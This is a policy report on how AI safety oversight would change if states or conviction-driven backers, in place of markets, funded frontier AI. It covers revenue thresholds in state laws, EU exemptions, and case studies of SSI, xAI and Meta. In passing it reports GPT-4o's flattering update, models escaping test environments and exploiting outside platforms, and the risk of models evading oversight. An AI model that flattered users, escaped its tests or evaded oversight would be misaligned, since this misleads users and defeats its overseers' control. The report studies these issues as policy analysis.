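# How AI Safety Changes When States or Committed Believers, Rather Than Markets, Fund Frontier AI

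## What would it mean for states or believers to pay for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work. They make their models more capable mainly by scaling, which means spending more on computing power, data and training. Investors and large technology firms fund this work because they expect to profit from what customers pay.

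If investors are wrong to expect a return from frontier AI, scaling might stop, or it might continue with other people's money. A government could decide that it needs the strongest models regardless of what they earn. A rich founder could keep paying out of a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, matters more than any return. Different people would then be able to make a developer act more safely, and they would have different tools for doing so. This report calls any such tool, whether a law, a contract term, an audit or a threat to resign, a safety lever.

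Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This can happen to any operator, whether a ministry or a company. The term does not cover the separate danger of a system that obeys its operators while they use it to do harm. Changing who funds frontier AI could reduce one of these dangers and increase the other.

### Where the money stands in December 2026

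Commercial returns have not collapsed. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering ever. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day (Marketplace, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By 4 December its shares were 45% above the offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Most of that revenue came from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026).

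Anthropic's weak point is its costs. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, mainly because it was buying computing power at short notice and high prices. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though revenue is still growing fast.

OpenAI looks shakier. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. Two flat months are weak evidence that revenue has reached a limit, particularly since *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it grew 50% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45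 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at that pace. It is also struggling to close a $20 billion funding round.

Large technology firms stand behind the labs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Demand for what they are building is strong, and Microsoft's finance chief says it still exceeds supply. Even so, Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day in October after reporting that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, partly because search advertising grew weakly (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). S&P Global,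 a rating agency, forecasts that six of the biggest spenders will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and will recover only by 2029 (cited in 王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

That is a long time to depend on investors' patience. If commercial funding did fail, lenders and shareholders would probably pull out before customers did, so a lab could run out of money while its products were more popular than ever.

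### Four kinds of payer

| Payer | What it wants | What would make it stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and return-seeking investors | Useful products; profit | A better or cheaper rival; returns that never arrive | Shareholders, regulators and courts |
| Civilian government | Public services, research, economic growth | Budget cuts, a scandal, a lost election | Legislature, auditors, voters |
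| Military and intelligence agencies | Advantage over adversaries; access that nobody can withdraw | A fading threat, or proof that the models add little | Head of government; legislators with security clearance |
| Conviction backers | AGI, built by people they trust | Lost faith, or an empty bank account | Often nobody outside the lab, beyond the general law |

The third column matters most for safety because a developer has to worry about whatever would make its payer leave. A customer can switch models in an afternoon after an embarrassing failure. A defence ministry that sees a rival catching up may respond to a failure by spending more. A believer can keep paying through years of losses and will leave only over something that affects the belief.

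A conviction-funded lab, in the strict sense, is one whose backers pay because they believe in its mission or in the importance of AGI, and who do not require near-term revenue. A state-funded programme is frontier development that a government pays for and directs, in its own laboratories or through contractors. A ministry that only buys chatbot subscriptions is a customer, and its purchases do not count as state funding in this sense. Real organisations mix these sources of money. OpenAI began as a non-profit that wanted to keep AGI away from ordinary commercial incentives, and senior staff left it to found Anthropic after disagreements about safety. Both companies now depend on sales and investment, and both also work for the US government. In mixed cases like these, it is useful to ask which payer could stop the work by withdrawing its money.

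### Degrees of state control

Paying for a lab differs from controlling it, and governments can gain a good deal of control without spending much. The mildest form of control is a contract in which an agency buys access to a model. The two sides negotiate terms of use, and either can refuse.

An equity stake gives the state a claim on profits, but it gives influence only if it comes with votes or board seats. In July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government such a stake. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have each expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that the labs want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and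 their own struggle to make money. If that is right, they are seeking a funder of last resort while they can still raise money from the markets.

Governments can go further and compel companies to work for them. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the US government require manufacturers to fill its orders first. The government has used it for metals, ships and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, medical supplies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, and the Pentagon threatened to invoke it in its February 2026 dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The Act's limits are uncertain. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, considers it unclear whether existing law lets the government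 force a company to make a product that does not yet exist. Retraining a model is a particularly difficult case because a government cannot specify in advance what the training should produce.

Soft nationalisation is the growth of government control over private labs through contracts, orders and regulation, without ownership. No single step amounts to a takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sorts the steps into stages:

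1. **Visibility.** Developers report on their models and computing clusters, and officials test the models.
2. **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over some releases, over who may use risky capabilities and over the publication of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
3. **Operational integration.** Labs run classified projects, which only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see, and the government steers their computing capacity.

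The United States has entered the first stage, most recently through Executive Order 14409, which invites labs to show the government certain models before release. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is under way and that outright seizure remains an option in a crisis. The Chinese government already shapes its labs through licences, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less to gain from owning them.

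In the most extreme case, the government would merge the leading labs' staff, chips and models into a single state project and own whatever it produced, on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Everything short of that last step can happen while customers still pay the bills. This is roughly the American position at the end of 2026, with control moving towards the state faster than the costs are. Control and costs could also move together. In jhallard's thought experiment, this happens without anyone setting out to nationalise anything. A government puts pressure on a lab until investors take fright. The lab can no longer meet its computing contracts, and its failure would hurt the large technology firms that depend on those contracts. The government therefore guarantees the lab's debts and asks for board seats and more classified work in return.

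### The case against expecting a full takeover

Much of a frontier lab's value lies in what its researchers know, which a government cannot seize. According to jhallard, there is no settled recipe for a leading model. Staff struggle to explain afterwards why training runs succeeded or disappointed, and a fairly small number of researchers have the judgement needed to get through them. This judgement is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down. Californian law lets those researchers move freely between employers, and many are rich enough not to work at all. Meta hired top researchers on packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, as of early 2026, still had not rejoined the leaders.

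A government that installs a new board at an AI lab still cannot order people to do their best work. In jhallard's scenario, the first to resign are senior alignment researchers, whose job is to make models behave as intended and who object most to retraining a model on official orders. The government ends up in charge of a company that has fallen behind the frontier and lost some of the staff best placed to notice danger. The scenario is invented, and a lab whose employees welcomed state work might behave differently. But the order of departures is plausible, which is a reason to doubt that a takeover would improve safety.

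A second obstacle is that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, has civilian customers. The Cairo Review describes labs tied into cloud contracts, energy deals, business software and consumer services, so a government that seized one would have to run all of that or shut it down. It would also face constitutional challenges and claims over compensation, intellectual property and liability. A state that mainly wants early access and a say over dangerous releases can get both without seizing a lab.

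These arguments are convincing if the labs are prosperous, but less so if returns have faded. Shares would then be cheap, and the owners might welcome a buyer. Rival labs would be hiring less, so a threat to resign would carry less weight, although researchers could still go abroad or into open-source work. Automation also weakens the arguments. jhallard concedes that as labs hand more of their research to AI systems, they come to depend on a few executives overseeing automated work instead of hundreds of irreplaceable people, and governments have long experience of managing executives. In the alarm after a military crisis or a catastrophic cyberattack, legal objections that look solid today might not cause much delay.

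### A friendly version, and its promise of openness

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the labs could fail as investments even if the public still found them useful. Their reasons are that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a little behind. If the labs do fail, they want the government to take them over and separate the research from the data centres. National laboratories under congressional oversight would do the research. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and the goal would change from AGI to usefulness.

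Investors have so far kept funding the labs, and Anthropic's record share sale came three months after the article, but this does not refute the proposal, which is conditional. The budget is a harder problem. Schneier and Sanders put the research and development portfolio that Congress manages at $200 billion. The four big technology firms plan to spend more than three times as much this year, though not all of it on frontier models. Schneier and Sanders answer that a public lab could stop duplicating its rivals' training runs and limit training to what the public benefit justifies. They are therefore proposing to slow scaling as well as to nationalise it. A government that took over the labs because it feared a rival would probably not accept those limits on training.

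Schneier and Sanders also write that under democratic oversight the models "could become open, transparent and responsive to the demands of the public". They give no evidence for this beyond the oversight itself, and "open" can mean either publishing a model's weights or allowing external scrutiny, in which people whom the developer does not employ or command examine what it builds and how it tests it. Public ownership guarantees neither, and the American government's conduct in 2026 is discouraging on external scrutiny. Its early-access scheme relies on classified tests. A Commerce Department page about companies that had agreed to voluntary evaluations disappeared soon after it went up. When officials brought about a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, they cited a way around its safeguards but offered no evidence or specifics, according to the Cairo Review. The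 government was examining other organizations' products in these cases, and would have had more to protect if it had owned them.

Private labs keep secrets too. Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model from the general public because it is so good at finding weaknesses in software, and a public lab with the same model would face the same choice. The public AI labs that Schneier and Sanders cite in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have not faced it because none of them works at the frontier. A nationalised lab's openness would depend on how dangerous its models were and which part of the government ran it. Schneier and Sanders propose a civilian agency but do not include a legal duty to publish its safety tests. With that duty, the agency could well be more open than today's companies.

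## Which checks on AI companies depend on revenue?

Outsiders have several safety checks on AI companies because those companies sell things to the public. Few of these checks depend on revenue itself. Some require a product that people can use, some require shareholders, and some require rival companies with money to hire. A lab funded by its founder may have neither a product nor outside shareholders, and the staff of a secret state programme may have no rival to move to.

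### What each check needs

Customers can stop using a model that harms them. If a coding model deletes a company's files, the company can switch to another developer's model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, so it would quickly see the lost revenue. This check works only if the customer notices the harm and has an alternative. It therefore works well against unreliable products but badly against dangers to other people. A firm that gets good code from a model has little reason to drop it just because the model might also help a stranger make a pathogen.

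Liability fills part of that gap. Injured people can sue a developer for negligence or for selling a defective product, and an insurer that might have to pay the damages has reason to ask about safeguards before setting a premium. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, adds no liability of its own. Claimants therefore depend on general law. A second Californian law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme of accredited auditors. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) says that a developer that is later sued can cite such an audit as relevant evidence, though the audit does not settle the case.

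Claimants can collect from a lab that has no revenue, as long as its backer has left enough money in it. A government is harder to sue. American law allows claims against the federal government for ordinary negligence, but not over policy judgements or wartime combat. It also protects a military contractor from many claims about a product's design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. The federal government mostly bears its own losses, so there is usually no insurer to examine the risks.

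A company with listed shares must publish audited accounts, quarterly results and the risks that a reasonable investor would want to know about. Shareholders and regulators can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic had to make such disclosures before its share sale. An unlisted lab with a single backer has no comparable duty to the public. Even a listed company only has to disclose the risks that matter to investors, which may not include a small chance of a disaster that mostly hurts other people.

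Model reports and outside tests are tied to release. Developers usually publish a report on a model's abilities and dangers, often called a system card, when they launch it. Outside testers tend to get access shortly before the launch, and they have bargaining power because the developer wants to launch. Officials can have bargaining power for the same reason. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases without specifying its criteria. The power to block a release gives officials much less influence over a lab that plans to use its new model only in-house than over a company that needs to sell it.

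Outside scrutiny of a model depends on public access rather than revenue. Once a model is on sale, any journalist, academic or hobbyist with a subscription can look for faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about. A lab that gave its model away would face the same scrutiny, and closer scrutiny if it published the weights. If a lab releases nothing, reporters have to rely on leaks.

Researchers can also threaten to join a competitor, as long as competitors can afford them. The threat is powerful, but staff do not always use it for safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, whose duty was to put the organisation's mission before profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff overruled the board by threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

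### The $500 million line

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses revenue to determine which AI developers have most of its duties. The act covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

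A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. When the developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally.

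A lab with no sales and no large affiliate is exempt from all of those requirements. It must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect the act's whistleblower protections. If it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as supported languages and intended uses. But the act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a lab without revenue that hid an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

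New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has the same gap. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. A lab with a rich backer and no customers could have met that test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Assembly's text (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but again only large developers can be fined for failing to report one.

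Illinois followed in July with the same threshold and a stronger duty. From 2028, large developers must pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted copy (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A draft federal bill also uses the $500 million threshold (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). The federal government may challenge all of these state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the New York and California laws as prime targets of a presidential order against state regulation of AI.

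Legislators chose revenue to spare small companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the issue because it invests in AI start-ups, defends the choice in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. It argues that revenue identifies the companies that can afford to comply, whereas small and large developers alike may spend heavily on training. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, written by an opponent of the law, replies that a developer's low revenue does not make its model safer. This objection is hard to answer for a conviction-funded lab, which could spend billions of dollars a year and still count as small.

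The gap is narrower than it first looks, for three reasons:

- **Today's leaders are far above the line.** OpenAI's revenue would have to fall by about 99% before it dropped out. A loss of faith among investors would not have that effect unless the company also stopped selling.
- **Affiliates count.** If a founder controls both the lab and a business with large sales, the business's revenue counts towards the lab's total. A founder who pays from the proceeds of shares already sold may leave the lab exempt.
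- **SB 53 does not define revenue.** Money from investors is not revenue in ordinary accounting, but American non-profits report donations as revenue. A lab that received $600 million a year in gifts might therefore be covered, and a contractor's income from the government would certainly count.

A threshold based on spending would close most of the remaining gap. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal mainly addresses the concern that training compute is a poor guide to a model's abilities, but it would also cover a lab with no sales. California could adopt something similar, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions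 by 1 January 2027, so that "large" developers are "well-resourced" ones. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which are not yet law, would apply baseline standards to all AI companies, with independent testing during training as well as before release.

### What the EU leaves out

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the developer can contest this. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, including free ones, so a lab without revenue must meet them if it launches a product there.

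The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces this exemption, which holds "regardless of the type of entity" and so covers private contractors as well as ministries. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a developer that sells one system to both armies and hospitals must still comply. If an army buys a civilian system, its military use of that system falls outside the Act, according to the recital that DATUREX reprints. The exemption's boundary is uncertain in places. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing, and that a court may narrow the exemption.

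The EU AI Act also has exclusions for research. One, summarized in INNOQ's *Article 2*, covers systems and models made solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. This second exclusion makes sense for a company that will soon launch a product and take on the full duties. But a lab that intends to train successive models until it reaches AGI, and to sell nothing on the way, could rely on it for years. The lab might lose the exclusion if it used a system for its own purposes inside the EU, because the Act counts that as putting the system into service.

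### One model, three builders

Suppose three American organisations each train the same model, which exceeds every compute threshold, in 2028. The first is a listed company that sells the model in the United States and Europe. The second is a lab whose founder funds it entirely from personal savings. It has no revenue or large affiliate, and it uses the model only internally, in the United States. The third is a defence agency that builds the model itself for military use.

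| Duty | Listed company | Lab without revenue | Defence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a report when it releases a model (California, New York) | Yes, with risk assessments | Basic facts only, and only if it releases the model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents (California, New York) | Yes | Yes, but without a fine for failing to | No |
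| Send regular summaries of risks from internal use (California, New York) | Yes | No | No |
| Commission a yearly independent audit (Illinois) | Yes | No | No |
| Meet the EU's duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Only if it places the model on the EU market | No |
| Publish audited accounts and material risks for investors | Yes | No | No |

The agency falls outside the state laws for a different reason than the lab does. The US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal agencies directly unless Congress clearly allows it, and New York's definition of a "person" lists only non-governmental bodies. A spending threshold in place of the revenue threshold would therefore cover the lab but not the agency, which only federal rules could regulate.

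If the agency hired the listed company to build the model, the company would stay above SB 53's revenue threshold. But the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a contract that forbade the company to disclose its tests could override the duty to publish them. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, and the company could redact its reports to protect national security.

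The checks in the first column are also weaker than they look. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of that size will hardly change its decisions. Requiring companies to publish documents could matter more, because a customer, shareholder or journalist who reads about a broken promise can seriously damage the company. A conviction-funded lab that had to publish the same documents would have fewer readers with any power over it. Extending the disclosure laws to such labs would give regulators more information but would not replace pressure from customers.

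### The case that commerce is itself a hazard

Losing commercial pressure could also make AI development safer, because a lab with nothing to sell has no launch date to meet. The first company to launch may win customers who never switch back, so a company that spends an extra week testing risks losing them to a rival.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in trials liked it, and OpenAI released it. The model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that releasing the update had been the wrong call, and that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery. Commercial incentives plausibly influenced both the model's behaviour and the decision to release it. But the public also noticed the problem within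 days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A lab without customers would have had less reason to build a flattering model, but also fewer people to report the problem.

Competition can also weaken promises. In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set conditions, including that it announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, but its safeguards now depended partly on what its least careful competitor did.

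Companies with products to protect also lobby. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opposition by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Commercial interests thus helped to widen the exemption for labs with few sales.

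These are good reasons to expect fewer rushed launches from a lab that does not need customers. Such a lab would also give criminals less opportunity to misuse its models, since it would not offer the models to millions of people. The argument is weaker for loss of control, which can begin before a model goes on sale. California's governor justified his new recommendations partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A lab with no products would still have to run such tests, and it might rely more on its own models for research. SB 53 requires developers to plan for models that circumvent oversight during internal use, but only if their revenue is above $500 million.

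## How do labs funded by conviction treat safety?

A lab whose investors are willing to wait for returns is free from the pressure to release early, but it can also lose the people who could block its decisions, especially if the founder can outvote everyone else.

Five developers have been partly insulated from investors. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling a product. DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund. Elon Musk controls xAI and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes. Donations funded OpenAI from 2015 to 2019. Only Safe Superintelligence and early OpenAI come close to the strict definition of a conviction-funded lab. Musk and Zuckerberg can overrule their investors, but their companies still compete for users.

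### Does patient money slow releases?

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI promised to build only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, under a business model that left safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It also committed to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

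SSI has raised about $8 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*: $1 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. It employs about 50 people and had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026. SSI's *Updates* (2025) consist of two short notices, about its first funding round and Gross's departure. SSI has not published a safety framework, and because it has no revenue, it probably falls outside most of California's law.

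A lab that needed sales could hardly have stayed silent for 29 months, so SSI's record fits the idea that patient funding removes the pressure to release. It is much weaker evidence that SSI spent the time on safety. A careful lab would look the same from outside as one whose research was failing or that was short of computing power. According to NVIDIA (2026), the chipmaker gained "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, and the deal will give SSI about ten times as much computing power. But Nvidia makes money when labs buy more chips, and the two companies announced no safety findings.

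SSI may also be becoming less insulated from commercial pressure. Its backers include venture capital funds such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which must eventually return money to their own investors. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within days, but none appeared. Sutskever had already softened the plan in a November 2025 interview. He accepted that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release, and said that SSI was considering a product, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*. A release would at least open the model to outside scrutiny.

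In an older example, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, when donors still funded the lab, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It released bigger versions in stages and published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A company with a product to launch would have found the delay harder to justify, but GPT-2 had little commercial value, so OpenAI lost almost no revenue by waiting.

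A lab can be insulated from investors only as long as the believers who fund it can afford the next training run. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015 but gave less than a seventh of that. To pay for scaling, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft put in $1 billion a few months later.

DeepSeek released models quickly even though it did not need venture capital or quick sales. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded, set up the lab in 2023 and paid for its early work. DeepSeek also gave its models' weights away. When it published R1 in January 2025, it wrote little about safety, and it added a fuller assessment only in the peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. US government testers, who had an interest in the comparison, reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to manipulate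 into performing malicious tasks. A lab that does not need revenue may still want fame, recruits or influence, and releasing a model early helps with all of them.

### Who could refuse Musk or Zuckerberg?

Musk founded xAI in 2023, merged it with his social network X in 2025, and had his rocket company, SpaceX, buy the merged company in February 2026. xAI's chatbot, Grok, was competing for users with better-known rivals. Musk's control gave people who might have objected to his decisions less power to do so, but it did not reduce the pressure to move quickly.

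In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Grok had praised Hitler on X that same week. Under a risk policy it published that year, xAI would accept the risk of loss of control if a model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which calls the policy "profoundly unserious". xAI then broke the policy with a coding model, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

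Some employees say they did object. Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Anonymous former staff quoted by Petrova (2026) called safety "a dead org" at the company, and one alleged that Musk wanted the model to be more "unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. By then, people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, some of them of children. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, though not necessarily over safety. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, by contrast, describes a company that hires safety researchers and publishes a model card for each frontier model.

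The merger with SpaceX brought xAI closer to public shareholders, since SpaceX was about to list its shares. SpaceX had to disclose its risks to prospective investors, and it included Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among them. It had also set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's images (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). Investors could do little about the problem except decline to buy shares, because Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026) and can elect the whole board (SpaceX's prospectus, *S-1/A*).

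Investors also showed little sign of wanting to object. Former OpenAI staff wrote to them about "unpriced risks" from xAI's safety record, according to an article on the website of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. An adviser to union pension funds complained that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). SpaceX's share sale was still the largest ever until Anthropic's. Even if xAI had been an ordinary company with one vote per share, its owners might well have let the same things happen.

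Public officials have pushed harder. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026 over sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented (Puri, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, 2026). New Mexico followed on 1 December and sued Musk personally, alleging that staff warnings were ignored (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). Courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

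Legislation has affected xAI too. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and said that it complied with the act. The version that xAI (2026) adopted in June takes its terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In it, xAI promises to develop, release or use a model only if xAI itself judges the risks acceptable. The passages on loss of control set no numerical limit.

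At Meta, advertising pays for the AI, and Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote him. Meta has published a safety framework and pays outsiders who find flaws, including some that bear on catastrophic risks. Its treatment of dissent is worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but that a non-disparagement agreement, which Meta actively enforces, undermines it. The press has sometimes changed Meta's conduct. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage after the reporters asked about it.

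At both companies, much of the effective pressure came from people who could see a public product or enforce a law. SSI faces far less of this pressure.

### What the safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants limits on advanced AI, publishes the best-known comparison of labs. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

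This table shows overall grades and grades in three of the six areas for seven of the companies. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Who has the votes | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shareholders and an independent trust | C+ | C+ | B | D+ | B+ |
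| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the board | C+ | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half | C | C | C- | D | B- |
| Meta | Its founder | D | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| xAI | Its founder | D | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Its founder | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Founders and outside investors | Not rated | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's grades are weak evidence that founder-controlled companies do worse on safety, because the gap depends heavily on how Google DeepMind is classified. On the institute's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4 points, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek average 0.8, while the other six companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai from China, average 1.5. But Alphabet's founders can also settle most shareholder votes. Moving Google DeepMind to the founder-controlled group changes the averages to 1.1 and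 1.4, which cuts the gap by more than half.

Other differences between the companies could explain what remains. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all trail the leaders, and a lab trying to catch up may do less safety work whoever owns it. Mistral came last despite ordinary commercial funding. The reviewers attributed DeepSeek's rating largely to Chinese regulation. Changes over time are also hard to attribute to ownership, since Musk controlled xAI both when it ranked fourth and when it fell to seventh, and Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout its rise from sixth to fourth. OpenAI's donor-funded years are also hard to compare, because its models then were too weak to do much harm.

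The index does not cover SSI. If it did, the reviewers would have to mark SSI down for publishing nothing, whatever it did in private, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and several others depend on published documents. A careful lab that published nothing would therefore score about the same as a reckless one. The index also cannot yet show whether a stock market listing improved xAI, because SpaceX sold the shares after the index stopped collecting evidence, and xAI's current framework came later still.

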